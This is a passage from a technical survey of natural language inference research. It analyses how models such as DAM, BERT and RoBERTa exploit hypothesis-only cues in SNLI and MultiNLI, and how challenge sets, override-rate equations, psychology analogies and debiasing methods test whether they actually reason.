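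Schwartz and Stanovsky also think that some of these correlations are worth learning. Readers fill gaps in a text with default assumptions, such as that people are happy to receive a gift, and a model without them would understand less. The argument is especially strong for NLI, where readers may use background knowledge.

Supporters of balanced data can reply that whether to remove a cue depends on the purpose. Gardner and colleagues accept that a system for classifying film reviews should exploit the fact that "amazing" is usually praise, but a test of whether the system understands how language expresses sentiment has to control for that cue. The argument about defaults is mainly about training data, so it gives little reason to leave cues in a test set. Balancing can also be useful when it is incomplete. Gardner and colleagues examined a subset of SNLI that earlier researchers had selected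 because its items were ambiguous for models. Training on this subset had produced models that generalised better, and it contained far fewer predictive words than a random sample of the same size. Schwartz and Stanovsky agree that balancing removes some spurious correlations and can improve generalisation, but they object to the goal of removing all of them.

### Heuristics in human judgements

If reasoning excluded the use of heuristics, people would often fail to qualify. The best-documented case is *belief bias*, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. *Intuitive Logic Revisited* gives two examples with made-up words:

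- If no ice creams are vons and some vons are hot, then some ice creams are not hot.
- If no expensive things are mets and some mets are diamonds, then some diamonds are inexpensive.

The ice-cream argument is invalid and the diamond argument is valid, but people are more likely to accept arguments like the ice-cream one. In *Is clinical, musculoskeletal pain associated with poorer logical reasoning?*, participants were right 99% of the time when belief agreed with logic and 55% of the time when the two conflicted. That 44-point gap is larger than any Easy-Hard gap in the 2018 results, although the reasoning test had only six items.

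Syllogisms are harder than most NLI items, however, and belief bias may not carry over from one to the other. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, gave people both syllogisms and simple NLI problems, such as what follows if puddles are bigger than seas. On the NLI problems, people did well whether or not the right answer was believable, with no statistically significant difference in accuracy. On the syllogisms, belief had a strong effect. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that abstract reasoning may be a matter of degree and sensitive to content, in people as well as in language models.

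The assumption that a premise entails any hypothesis made of its words misleads NLI models, but people don't seem to share it. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built the challenge set HANS to expose this heuristic. Crowd workers scored 75% on the entailed items they saw and 77% on the non-entailed ones, whereas someone using the heuristic would do well only on the entailed ones. Careless guessing could also produce similar error rates on both, but three linguists scored 97% overall.

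How belief and logic interact in people is still disputed. The accounts in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* include one in which people accept believable conclusions uncritically and reason carefully only about unbelievable ones, and another in which they reason first and fall back on belief when the premises don't settle the matter. *Conflict Detection and Logical Complexity* describes evidence that logic can also interfere with judgments of belief. In the studies it covers, people who had to judge quickly whether a conclusion was believable were slower and made more errors when its logical validity conflicted with its believability.

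A neural network can also use both rules and associations. Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing machine-learned representations*, trained InferSent on comparisons such as "X is more cheerful than Y". It applied the rules correctly to 96% of test items with noun phrases it had never seen. But when a phrase had appeared in training with only one type of comparison, accuracy on the other type was 61% to 68%. The network had learned a fairly general rule, but familiar associations interfered with it. Dasgupta and colleagues liken this to belief bias, except that people can overcome the bias by thinking longer and this network can't.

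### Three standards for "reasoning"

Whether a model reasons or follows cues depends on what counts as reasoning. Researchers in this dispute have used at least three standards, and a model can meet one without meeting the others.

*Using both sentences* is the weakest standard. A model meets it if its answer depends on the premise, which the premise-editing experiments test. Srikanth and Rudinger defend only the claim that models meet this standard, so their result doesn't contradict the claim that models rely heavily on cues. The Easy-Hard gap is little evidence about whether a model meets it, because a model that weighs a cue against the premise on every item can still have a gap.

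*Getting the right answer when cues mislead* is more demanding, and Dasgupta and colleagues test it clearly. If the woman is more cheerful than the man, "The woman is not more cheerful than the man" is a contradiction and "The man is not more cheerful than the woman" is an entailment. Both hypotheses contain exactly the same words, including "not", so a model that ignores word order can get at most one of them right.

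A model can fail such tests for other reasons, because items on which a cue gives the wrong answer often contain other unfamiliar material. Joshi and colleagues tested BERT on non-entailed pairs with high word overlap. It got 82.5% right when the pairs came from MultiNLI but 12.9% when they came from HANS, which uses constructions that are rare in MultiNLI. For a larger version of RoBERTa, the figures were 93.6% and 56.2%. The degree to which a model meets this standard therefore depends on the sentences as well as the cue.

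The Easy-Hard gap bears on this standard only indirectly, because only some Hard items have a cue that points to the wrong label. Others have no strong cue or a doubtful label.

*Computing intermediate steps that match the inference* is the most demanding. For the dogs in the field, a model would have to represent dogs as animals and the field as outdoors, and derive its answer from both. Testing this requires evidence about the model's internal computation. Bell and Wang object to requiring human-like mechanisms because there is no settled account of the human ones, so almost any function could count as human-like or as spurious. A weaker version avoids this objection by requiring only steps that would justify the answer, whether or not people take them.

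The Easy-Hard gap can't show whether a model meets even this modest standard. A model might do equally well on both subsets because it has memorised enough word pairs, while one that takes all the right steps might still show a large gap if a cue then outweighs an uncertain result.

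## What easy and hard accuracy can establish on their own

The two accuracies can rule out that a model simply copies the hypothesis-only classifier. Such a model would score 100% on the Easy items and 0% on the Hard ones, but DAM scored 69.4% on SNLI Hard. To learn more from the two numbers, we have to assume something about how the model reaches its answers.

### A model with an override rate

Suppose that on a share $s$ of the items, the model follows the cue whatever the premise says. This share is its *override rate*. On the other items it compares the two sentences and is right with probability $a$, its inference accuracy. The simplest version of this model treats the classifier's answer as the cue, so the cue is right on every Easy item and wrong on every Hard one:

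$$\text{Easy} = s + (1-s)\,a \qquad\qquad \text{Hard} = (1-s)\,a$$

Subtracting the Hard equation from the Easy one shows that the accuracy gap equals the override rate, $s$. For DAM on SNLI, the accuracies that Gururangan and colleagues reported give $s$ = 0.924 − 0.694 = 0.23 and $a$ = 0.694 / 0.77 = 0.90. DAM would be following the cue on 23% of the items and getting 90% of the rest right.

This only works if inference accuracy is the same on both subsets. If it is $a_E$ on Easy items and $a_H$ on Hard ones, the gap becomes

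$$\text{Easy} - \text{Hard} = s + (1-s)(a_E - a_H)$$

There are now three unknowns, which two observations cannot determine. Every row of this table reproduces DAM's scores of 92.4% and 69.4%.

| Override rate | Inference accuracy on Easy | Inference accuracy on Hard |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.4% | 69.4% |
| 10% | 91.6% | 77.1% |
| 23% | 90.1% | 90.1% |
| 30.6% | 89.0% | 100% |

The last row gives the upper limit on $s$. A model that follows the classifier on a Hard item gets that item wrong, so $s$ can be at most 100% − 69.4% = 30.6%. The best RoBERTa model in *Adversarial NLI* scored 84.7% on the same Hard subset, so its limit is 15.3%.

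The top of DAM's range is implausible because it would require DAM to be better at inference on Hard items than on Easy ones. If Hard items are at least as difficult as Easy ones, the override rate is no higher than the gap, 23%. If wrong labels account for about 10 points of the gap, as in the earlier calculation with 5% label noise, it is about 14%. Testing on more items would not narrow this range much, because the margin of error on DAM's gap is already below 2 points with about 3,240 Hard items.

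A model can use cues and still have an override rate of zero. In these equations, a model that weighs the cue against the premise on every item has $s = 0$ and a higher $a_E$ than $a_H$. The first row of the table therefore fits both a model that uses cues on every item and a model that never uses them but is less accurate on the Hard items because they are more difficult.

### The same equations in psychology

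Psychologists have used these equations since 1991 and have argued about the same assumption. *Attention, memory and consciousness* (Balota, 2026) tells the history of Larry Jacoby's process dissociation procedure, which estimates how much an automatic and a controlled mental process each contribute to a person's answers. The procedure compares a condition where both processes lead to the same answer with one where they conflict. Jacoby's equation for the first condition, $R + F - RF$, is the Easy accuracy equation with different letters.

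Lindsay and Jacoby applied the procedure to the Stroop task, in which people name the colour a word is printed in while ignoring the word, which may name another colour. They checked whether they could change one estimate without changing the other. The estimate for word reading was 0.56 when most trials had matching words and colours, and 0.30 when most had conflicting ones. The estimate for colour naming changed little (0.84 and 0.88). Degrading the colours changed only the estimate for colour naming.

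Critics doubt that the two processes are independent, and Balota calls the assumption that each process works the same way in both conditions another strong one. This second assumption is easier to defend for the Stroop task than for NLI. A Stroop experimenter chooses which word to print in which colour, so the matching and conflicting trials can be alike in everything else. The Easy and Hard subsets come from sorting existing items, so the two subsets may also differ in difficulty and label quality.

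NLI models don't pass the check that Lindsay and Jacoby used. We can see this by applying the equations to the experiment in which Liu and colleagues removed the SNLI training items with strong word patterns. Compared with training on a random sample of the same size, training on the remaining items lowers InferSent's override rate from 41% to 25%, but it also lowers inference accuracy from 95% to 82%. Inference accuracy also falls by about 10 points for DAM and ESIM. Perhaps the models had also learned real inferences from the deleted items, or perhaps $s$ and $a$ don't correspond to separate processes in these networks.

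### Which wrong answer the model gives

The kind of error a model makes can supply the missing third observation. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave 54 language models a text version of the Stroop task. Average accuracy was 92.6% when the word and the colour label matched and 55.5% when they conflicted. On the conflicting trials, the models answered with the word itself 37.6% of the time, which accounts for more than four fifths of their errors. People did so 4.2% of the time. The models' errors show that the word was leading them to wrong answers.

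The same count is possible for NLI, because every Hard item has two wrong labels and the classifier chose one of them. If DAM had an override rate of 23% and its other errors were random, about 88% of its errors on Hard items would match the classifier's answer. If its errors were all unrelated to the cue, about half would match. Gururangan and colleagues report only accuracies, so we can't tell from their paper which figure is closer to DAM's actual rate.

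Wrong labels would make the result hard to interpret, though, so someone would have to correct them first. A mislabelled item often ends up in the Hard subset because the classifier gave the correct answer. Under the assumptions of the label-noise calculation, this is true of 82% of the mislabelled Hard items. A perfect reasoner would therefore agree with the classifier on 82% of these items and would look as if it were following cues. The Stroop task doesn't have this problem, since nobody disputes which colour the label names.

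### Gains and losses

One relation between the scores needs no assumptions about how the model works. Let $c$ be the hypothesis-only classifier's accuracy, which is also the share of items that are Easy. A full model's overall accuracy is $c \cdot \text{Easy} + (1-c) \cdot \text{Hard}$, so

$$\text{Full} - c \;=\; \underbrace{(1-c)\cdot\text{Hard}}_{\text{gains}} \;-\; \underbrace{c\,(1-\text{Easy})}_{\text{losses}}$$

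Gains are the items the full model gets right and the classifier gets wrong, and losses are the reverse. For DAM on SNLI, the gains are 0.33 × 69.4% = 22.9% of all items and the losses are 0.67 × 7.6% = 5.1%. The difference is 17.8 points, which matches, apart from rounding, the full model's accuracy minus the classifier's (84.7% − 67.0% = 17.7 points).

*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) applies the same identity to a different task, finding the step at which an AI agent went wrong. On one benchmark, GPT-4.1 read everything up to the current turn, while a simple classifier saw only the words of that turn. Each was right on 82 of 163 failures, but they shared only 36 of these, so each was right on 46 that the other got wrong. GPT-4.1 was right on 57% of the failures that the classifier got wrong, slightly more than its overall 50%.

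Researchers sometimes subtract a model's score on part of the input from its score on the full input and treat the difference as all that the rest of the input contributed. *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) studies a task in which a model must choose which of two statements connects a reason to a claim. BERT's best score was 77%, and it reached 71% when given only the two statements. Niven and Kao write that this leaves "only six percentage points" to explain. They attribute those points to further cues in the reasons and claims, and conclude that cues account for all of BERT's performance.

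But the six-point difference is the share of items that BERT got right only with the full input, minus the share that only the statements-only version got right. The first share could be anywhere from 6% of the test set, if the second is zero, to 29%, if BERT got right everything the statements-only version missed. Niven and Kao's second test set gives better evidence. Each item also appears there with its claim negated and the other statement correct, so cues in the statements alone don't help. BERT's best score on it was 53%, against 50% for guessing.

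### Lucky guesses in the Easy subset

The override model treats every answer from the classifier as a cue. Many of those answers must be closer to guesses, because some hypotheses contain nothing that points to a label. Suppose a share $k$ of the items has a cue that is always right, and the classifier guesses among the three labels on the rest. Then

$$0.67 = k + \frac{1-k}{3}$$

and $k$ is 0.505. Only about half of the SNLI test items would have a usable cue. Lucky guesses would be 16.5% of all items, or about a quarter of the Easy subset.

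A split of this kind would also be unstable. A second classifier that used the same cues but guessed independently would score the same 67%, yet it would move a third of the first classifier's Hard items into Easy and about 16% of the Easy items into Hard.

Real cues are sometimes wrong. Niven and Kao describe a cue by its *coverage*, the share of items it applies to, and its *productivity*, the share of those items it gets right. In their dataset, choosing the statement with "not" applies to 64% of the items and is right on 61% of those. A model that did this and guessed on the rest would score about 57%. Many combinations of coverage and productivity give the same accuracy. All the rows below give 67% on SNLI.

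| How often the cue is right | Items with a cue | Lucky guesses among Easy items | Misleading cues among Hard items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51% | 25% | 0% |
| 85% | 65% | 17% | 30% |
| 75% | 81% | 10% | 61% |
| 67% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

We can't tell which row is right from the classifier's score alone. When the strong patterns that Liu and colleagues collected all agree, they are correct about 84% of the time, which is close to the second row, but most cues are weaker than those patterns.

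The 30.6% limit therefore applies to how often DAM could have copied the classifier, including its guesses, and not to how often DAM could have followed cues, because a Hard item may have no cue to follow. In the first row, where cues are never wrong, a model that followed the cue on every item that had one (about half the test set) and inferred with 69.4% accuracy on the rest would score 92.5% on Easy and 69.4% on Hard, almost exactly DAM's scores. Real cues are less reliable than this, so DAM probably didn't work this way, but the two accuracies don't rule it out. The experiments with rewritten premises are a better check.

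### Cues that remain in the Hard subset

A model can also do well on Hard items without inference, by using cues that a hypothesis-only classifier can't detect. Feng and colleagues built two artificial versions of SNLI to show this. For the first, they copied each item three times, gave each copy a different label, and replaced the premise with the name of that label. Every hypothesis occurs equally often with all three labels, so a hypothesis-only classifier can't do better than chance. A model that sees the premise can read the label from it.

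A classifier that saw only the premises would expose this trick, so the second version hides the label better by putting a code letter in each sentence. In the most extreme form, the dataset contains only the nine letter pairs and no sentences. If someone split either dataset with a hypothesis-only classifier, about two thirds of the items would be Hard, and a full model could score 100% on them without understanding anything.

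Feng and colleagues' Hard items are the ones that their own hypothesis-only BERT model got wrong, not the ones that fastText got wrong in 2018. In the real SNLI data, giving the model the last noun of the premise produced a net gain equal to 15% of these Hard items. A net gain is gains minus losses, so the model with the noun must have got at least 15% of the Hard items right, and more if it also got wrong some Easy items that the hypothesis-only model had got right. Some of these extra gains and losses would come from the two networks guessing differently.

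These solutions may not all use cues. Feng and colleagues consider the extra noun useless to a person, and "camera" is poor evidence about whether a boy is crying. But in their other example, the noun is "train" and the hypothesis is "A boy is playing with toys." The premise describes a boy with his toy train, so the noun is part of what makes the hypothesis true. Even so, a model given only one word of the premise can't compare the two sentences in full, yet it solves some Hard items.

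Word overlap is another cue that a model can use only if it sees both sentences. Ignatev and colleagues ranked the hypotheses for each premise by BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences, and labelled the closest match as entailment, the most distant as contradiction, and the one in between as neutral. This rule was right on 44.6% of their Hard items and 39.1% of their Easy ones. Each sample had fewer than 300 items, so the difference between the two scores could be due to chance. But the Hard score is well above chance, which shows that the Hard items still contain a cue.

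High accuracy on the Hard subset shows that the model uses information beyond what the hypothesis-only classifier learned. That information may be the meaning of the premise or a cue that involves both sentences, so high accuracy doesn't prove that the model is performing inference.

### Splitting the items three ways

A better split would sort test items by their cues instead of by whether a classifier was right. It would have three groups: items whose cues agree with the label, items with no cue, and items whose cues oppose the label. Lucky guesses would no longer affect the grouping, because items without a cue would have their own group.

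Two earlier papers partly separate items by how their cues relate to the correct label. Liu and colleagues separated items whose cues agree with the label from those whose cues oppose it, but grouped items with no cues together with items whose cues conflict. *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2022) sorts items by whether their cues occur with the label they correlate with in training, and leaves items with conflicting cues out of both its easy and hard subsets.

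With three groups, the simple override model becomes testable. It has two unknowns, and there are now three observations:

$$\text{agrees} = s + (1-s)\,a \qquad \text{no cue} = a \qquad \text{opposes} = (1-s)\,a$$

The second and third accuracies give $s$ and $a$, which then predict the first. The table shows these predictions for the models that Liu and colleagues trained on SNLI, with their mixed remainder as a rough substitute for the group without cues.

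| Model | Implied override rate | Predicted accuracy where cues agree | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| InferSent | 28.8% | 87.7% | 97.2% |
| DAM | 26.2% | 88.3% | 97.8% |
| ESIM | 20.8% | 89.0% | 97.7% |
| BERT | 20.5% | 91.7% | 98.2% |
| XLNet | 18.2% | 91.8% | 98.0% |
| RoBERTa | 16.4% | 92.2% | 98.9% |

The prediction is 6 to 10 points too low for every model. The imperfect middle group is unlikely to be the reason, because the equations would fit DAM only if its accuracy without cues were about 97%, and it was 84% on the mixed remainder. So a single override rate with a single inference accuracy doesn't describe these models. Either the agreeing items are easier or better labelled than the others, or the models combine cues with the premise in some other way.

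Researchers would need to choose the items without a cue carefully. In NLI, nearly every word is slightly associated with some label, so the number of items without cues depends on where they set the threshold. Psychologists have the same difficulty with the Stroop task, where a neutral trial may show an unrelated word or a row of symbols. Balota notes that estimates of how much a matching word helps and a conflicting word hurts vary with the choice of neutral trial.

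Accuracy would probably fall from the first group to the third under most explanations, so this decline alone would not distinguish them. The explanations differ in what should happen to the opposing items under further checks.

| Explanation | Accuracy on opposing items after correcting the labels | People on opposing items | Model's errors on opposing items |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model follows cues whatever the premise says | Still low, even where the premise is clear | Little or no drop | Mostly the label the cue suggests |
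| The model weighs cues against the premise | Low mainly where the premise is unclear | Little or no drop | Mostly the label the cue suggests |
| Many labels are wrong | Close to accuracy on items without cues | A drop that disappears with the corrected labels | Mostly the cue's label before correction, no clear pattern after |
| The inferences are harder | Still low | A drop that remains | No strong preference for the cue's label |

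Correcting the labels of the opposing items would take fairly little work. The SNLI test set has 327 by Liu and colleagues' definition, about a tenth as many as Nie and colleagues relabelled for ChaosNLI. But DAM's accuracy on so few items has a margin of error of about 5 points, so the results could show a large override rate but would leave a small one uncertain.

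## Tests that separate a gap in training data from an inability to infer

A model may fail on items where cues mislead because its training data contained few or no counterexamples to those cues, or because it can't learn the inference. Better data would fix the first problem but not the second. Accuracy on a fixed test set doesn't show which problem a model has, so researchers have changed the training data or the training objective and checked which errors disappear. Most of these experiments used models from 2016 to 2019, so the scores are dated, but the methods still apply to newer models.

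### Three rules based on word overlap

McCoy and colleagues built HANS to test for three rules that a model might learn from MultiNLI. Under each rule, the model answers "entailment" for a certain kind of hypothesis. Each rule after the first is a special case of the one above it in the table. The table shows how many MultiNLI training items fit each rule, how many contradict it, and how BERT did on HANS after fine-tuning on MultiNLI.

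| Rule: a premise entails | Premise and hypothesis where it fails | Training items that fit / contradict it | BERT, entailed items | BERT, non-entailed items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| any sentence made of its words (*lexical overlap*) | The doctors visited the lawyer. / The lawyer visited the doctors. | 2,158 / 261 | 95% | 16% |
| any unbroken run of its words (*subsequence*) | The senator near the lawyer danced. / The lawyer danced. | 1,274 / 72 | 99% | 4% |
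| any complete grammatical unit in it (*constituent*) | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. / The actor slept. | 1,004 / 58 | 98% | 16% |

HANS has 30,000 items, 1,000 from each of 30 sentence templates. Half are entailed, so guessing would score 50%. BERT was 84% accurate on ordinary MultiNLI items but labeled nearly every HANS item an entailment. When the hypothesis swapped the subject and object of the premise, BERT was never right. Crowd workers did about equally well on entailed and non-entailed items.

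A hypothesis-only classifier can't detect word overlap, so these errors don't directly explain the Easy-Hard gap. But HANS is useful for studying what causes such errors, because its labels are mostly clear and a program can generate as many items as an experiment needs.

McCoy and colleagues mainly blame the training data. Only 261 of MultiNLI's 392,702 training items contradict the lexical overlap rule, and 133 of those have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, as in "I don't care" and "I care." A model can handle those 133 by adding a rule about negation and keeping the overlap rule. BERT also seems to have had the grammar it needed, since earlier work found that the same pretrained model does well at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects.

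### Adding the missing examples

To test this explanation, McCoy and colleagues retrained the models on MultiNLI plus 30,000 new items from the HANS templates. BERT and ESIM then scored 99% or higher on every part of HANS, and their MultiNLI accuracy rose slightly. So both could learn to label these items once the training data included similar ones.

DAM still scored only 26% on the non-entailed lexical overlap items after training on added examples of this kind, and its MultiNLI accuracy fell from 72.4% to 66.0%. DAM ignores word order, so it represents "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors" identically, and more training data cannot teach it to distinguish them.

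To check whether BERT had just memorised the templates, McCoy and colleagues ran five more rounds of training, each time leaving out six of the 30 templates and testing the model on those six. The results below are averages over all 30 templates.

| BERT's average accuracy | Trained on MultiNLI only | Trained with the other templates added |
|---|---|---|
| Non-entailed items | 12% | 56% |
| Entailed items | 98% | 73% |
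| All items | 55% | 64% |

Some of what BERT learned carried over to new sentence types. Its accuracy on items with swapped subjects and objects, for example, rose from 0% to 100%, although it had seen no such items in training. But BERT also learned new shortcuts. In one round, the training data included passive premises only in non-entailed items, and BERT apparently learned that a passive premise means non-entailment. Its accuracy on entailed passives, such as "The authors were supported by the tourists" paired with "The tourists supported the authors", fell from 100% to 0%.

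Results were also mixed on sentences from another source, the comparisons of Dasgupta and colleagues ("X is more cheerful than Y"). Training with all the HANS-like items raised BERT's accuracy on non-entailed pairs from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

### One hundred copies of BERT

The HANS results for BERT came from a single training run. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT on MultiNLI 100 times, varying only the random starting weights of the final classification layer and the order of the training items.

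On ordinary MultiNLI items, every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the items on average. The runs differed far more on the non-entailed parts of HANS.

| Non-entailed HANS items | Lowest run | Average | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| of these, swapped subject and object | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Subsequence | 1% | 5% | 14% |
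| Constituent | 3% | 13% | 24% |

Every run was at least 93% accurate on the entailed lexical overlap items, so the better runs were not simply answering "non-entailment" more often. Some runs had therefore learned from MultiNLI alone to use word order in some of these cases. So a BERT model that scores 0% on swapped subjects and objects doesn't show that the architecture can't learn the distinction, or even that it can't be learned from MultiNLI. But no run did well on the subsequence items, so random variation between runs was not enough to produce a model that handles those.

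McCoy, Min and Linzen suggest that training can reach many different solutions that fit MultiNLI about equally well, and that chance decides which one a run reaches. Later work by Juneja and colleagues supports this. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports their finding that the runs that did well on the lexical overlap items and the runs that failed lie in separate basins of the loss landscape. Roughly, this means that gradually changing the weights of one kind of model into those of the other would raise the training loss along the way.

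Accuracy on the Hard subset probably varies less between runs, because Hard items come from the same source as the training data. But the subset may not show which of these solutions a model has learned, because sentences that contradict the overlap rules are as rare there as in the rest of the corpus.

### Inoculation by fine-tuning

McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 items to the training data, enough to teach a model a new task. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed using far fewer. They take a model that does well on its original test set but badly on a challenge set, train it further on a small number of challenge items, in some cases only 100, and test it again on both sets.

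They tried this with ESIM and DAM, both trained on MultiNLI, on five "stress tests" that Naik and colleagues had generated automatically. The word overlap test adds the pointless phrase "and true is true" to the hypothesis, and the negation test adds "and false is not true". The length test adds "and true is true" to the premise five times. The fourth test introduces spelling errors, and the fifth requires reasoning about numbers.

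| Result of the extra training | Conclusion Liu, Schwartz and Smith draw | Stress tests |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge accuracy recovers and original accuracy holds | The original training data lacked variety | Word overlap, negation |
| Neither accuracy changes much | The model has a basic weakness | Spelling errors, length |
| Original accuracy falls | The challenge items conflict with the original data, for example because they have different artifacts | Numerical reasoning |

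The negation test is the most relevant to the Easy-Hard gap because it adds a fixed phrase containing "not", which is a cue for contradiction. ESIM recovered over 90% of its lost accuracy after training on 100 of these items, less than 0.03% of the size of the MultiNLI training set. Its original failure was therefore easy to correct, but ESIM could have corrected it by learning to ignore the phrase. The result doesn't show that ESIM learned how "not" changes the meaning of a sentence.

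On numerical reasoning, ESIM needed 100 items to close the accuracy gap completely and DAM needed 750. Liu, Schwartz and Smith doubt that either model learned arithmetic from so few examples. They found that three simple rules label more than 80% of this test correctly. For instance, 35% of the hypotheses contain "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those are neutral.

A failure to improve is also limited evidence, because it shows only that the model didn't adapt to that number of items with that training procedure. More data might still have helped. For ESIM, the length test had lowered accuracy by only 2.5 points, so there was little to recover.

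Later results often resemble the third row of the table. In *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021), RoBERTa-large judged hypotheses against tables of facts. Further training on 100 to 300 altered items improved its accuracy on similar altered items but lowered it on the original test sets. Román Jaimes's training with rewritten premises likewise increased the number of pairs judged correctly but lowered accuracy on ordinary SNLI items by 5 points.

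Inoculating a model with Hard items would also be a problem because the model could improve by learning the reverse of each cue. The training set would contain only items that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong, so "nobody" would rarely appear with the contradiction label.

### Product of experts

Another approach keeps all the training items but makes cues less useful during training. Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, tested a method called *product of experts*. It trains the full model together with a hypothesis-only model and multiplies their predictions:

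$$p_C(y) = \frac{p_B(y)\,p_M(y)}{\sum_k p_B(k)\,p_M(k)}$$

Here $p_B$ is the hypothesis-only model's probability for label $y$, $p_M$ is the full model's, and $p_C$ is the combined probability. Training adjusts the full model to reduce $-\log p_C$ for the gold label. Afterwards, the researchers discard the hypothesis-only model and test the full model alone.

Suppose a hypothesis contains "nobody". The hypothesis-only model gives contradiction a probability of 80% and the other two labels 10% each, while the full model gives each label a third. The combined prediction is then the same as the hypothesis-only model's.

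- If the gold label is contradiction, the loss is $-\ln 0.8 = 0.22$. In ordinary training it would be $-\ln \tfrac{1}{3} = 1.10$. The full model has little to gain from learning the cue, because the hypothesis-only model already supplies it.
- If the gold label is entailment, the loss is $-\ln 0.1 = 2.30$. To make entailment the most likely label overall, the full model has to favour it over contradiction by more than 8 to 1, and it can only find grounds for that in the premise.

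Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues also tested *debiased focal loss*, which multiplies each item's ordinary loss by $(1-p_B)^2$, where $p_B$ is the probability the hypothesis-only model assigns to the gold label. In the same example, this factor is 0.04 if the gold label is contradiction and 0.81 if it is entailment.

The table shows their SNLI results. They report accuracy on the full test set and the Hard subset, and the other two columns can be calculated from those figures if 67% of the items are Easy.

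| SNLI accuracy (%) | Full | Easy (calculated) | Hard | Easy-Hard gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary training | 90.53 | 95.5 | 80.53 | 14.9 |
| BERT, product of experts | 90.11 | 94.0 | 82.15 | 11.9 |
| BERT, debiased focal loss | 89.57 | 92.8 | 83.01 | 9.8 |
| InferSent, ordinary training | 84.24 | 91.8 | 68.91 | 22.9 |
| InferSent, product of experts | 80.35 | 83.6 | 73.69 | 9.9 |
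| InferSent, debiased focal loss | 73.54 | 73.8 | 73.05 | 0.7 |

Product of experts raised both models' accuracy on the Hard items and lowered it on the full test set, though BERT lost only 0.4 points overall. InferSent's gap between Easy and Hard accuracy shrank by 13 points, 8 from lower accuracy on the Easy items and 5 from higher accuracy on the Hard ones. Debiased focal loss nearly closed InferSent's gap but lowered its overall accuracy by about 11 points.

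### What a smaller gap proves

If the gap shrinks after this kind of training, it depended partly on how the model was using cues. The training items and the network are unchanged, so neither missing data nor a limit of the network can explain the model's earlier errors on the Hard items it now gets right.

The gap could also shrink without any improvement in inference. A model that just gives the hypothesis-only classifier's answer less often will do better on Hard items and worse on Easy ones. Guessing between the other two labels would score 50% on Hard and 0% on Easy. This effect could partly explain InferSent's results.

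BERT's results on MultiNLI are better evidence of improvement. On the mismatched development set, product of experts raised its accuracy from 77.6% to 79.2% on the Hard items and from 84.5% to 84.9% overall. If BERT had gained on the Hard items by avoiding the classifier's answer, it would have lost accuracy on the Easy items, and its overall score should have fallen. *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2022) reports a similar result from adding generated training items that weaken the cues. Accuracy rose on both the full SNLI test set and its Hard subset.

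The improvement is narrow, though. Training BERT on MultiNLI to rely less on hypothesis cues did not improve its HANS accuracy, which went from 61.9% to 60.4%. When Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues replaced the hypothesis-only model with one based mainly on word overlap, HANS accuracy rose to 66.3%, but accuracy on the Hard items rose by only 0.4 points. If either method had made BERT generally better at inference, both scores should have improved.

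Methods that try to remove the cues from a model's representation of the hypothesis have worked less well. One method, by Belinkov and colleagues, lowered InferSent's Hard accuracy from 68.9% to 66.3%. A similar method in *HypoNLI* narrowed the gap by less than Liu and colleagues had hoped, and they suspect that it also interfered with inference. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues explain that this might happen because the features a hypothesis-only model uses can include some that a full model needs.

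SNLI may also leave little room for improvement. If 17% of the Hard labels are wrong, as Vu and colleagues' figures suggest, a perfect reasoner would score about 83%, and BERT with debiased focal loss scored 83.0%. The remaining errors on the Hard subset are therefore weak evidence of an inability to infer, though this score doesn't make BERT a perfect reasoner, because models also match some of the wrong labels.

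The random-premise test of Elazar and colleagues could also be solved by adding training data. Training on randomly paired sentences as well raised T5-large's score on that test to nearly 100% and left its ordinary accuracy at 89.3%. The unchanged accuracy suggests that the model learned how to label unrelated pairs but kept using cues on ordinary items, since its accuracy there would probably have changed if it had stopped.

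### Cues that remain inside the model

A model that follows a cue less often may still represent it internally. Mendelson and Belinkov tested this in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*. They trained a *probe* on each of their BERT models, with and without debiasing. A probe is a simple classifier that receives only a model's internal representation of a sentence pair. The probes predicted whether the hypothesis contained a negation word, whether all its words occurred in the premise, or whether it was an unbroken run of words from the premise.

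They measured how easily a probe could find this information with a compression score:

$$\mathcal{C} = \frac{L_{\text{unif}}}{L_{\text{online}}}$$

$L_{\text{unif}}$ is the number of bits needed to send the right answers without the representation, and $L_{\text{online}}$ is the number needed when a probe learns to predict those answers from the representation. A score of 1 means the representation doesn't help, and higher scores mean the cue is easier to extract from it.

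| BERT on MultiNLI | Compression, word overlap | Accuracy on non-entailed lexical overlap items in HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 1.9 | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.2 | 38.9% |
| Fine-tuning with debiasing (eight versions) | 3.6 to 4.9 | 53.2% to 75.3% |

Fine-tuning made the overlap cue easier for probes to detect, and every debiasing method made it even easier. Yet the debiased models did better on the items where that cue misleads. On SNLI, probes also detected negation words more easily in the debiased models, which did at least as well as the ordinary model on the Hard subset. Across the datasets and cues that Mendelson and Belinkov compared, cues were usually easier to detect in models with better challenge scores. Negation on MultiNLI was an exception, and each comparison included only six to eight models.

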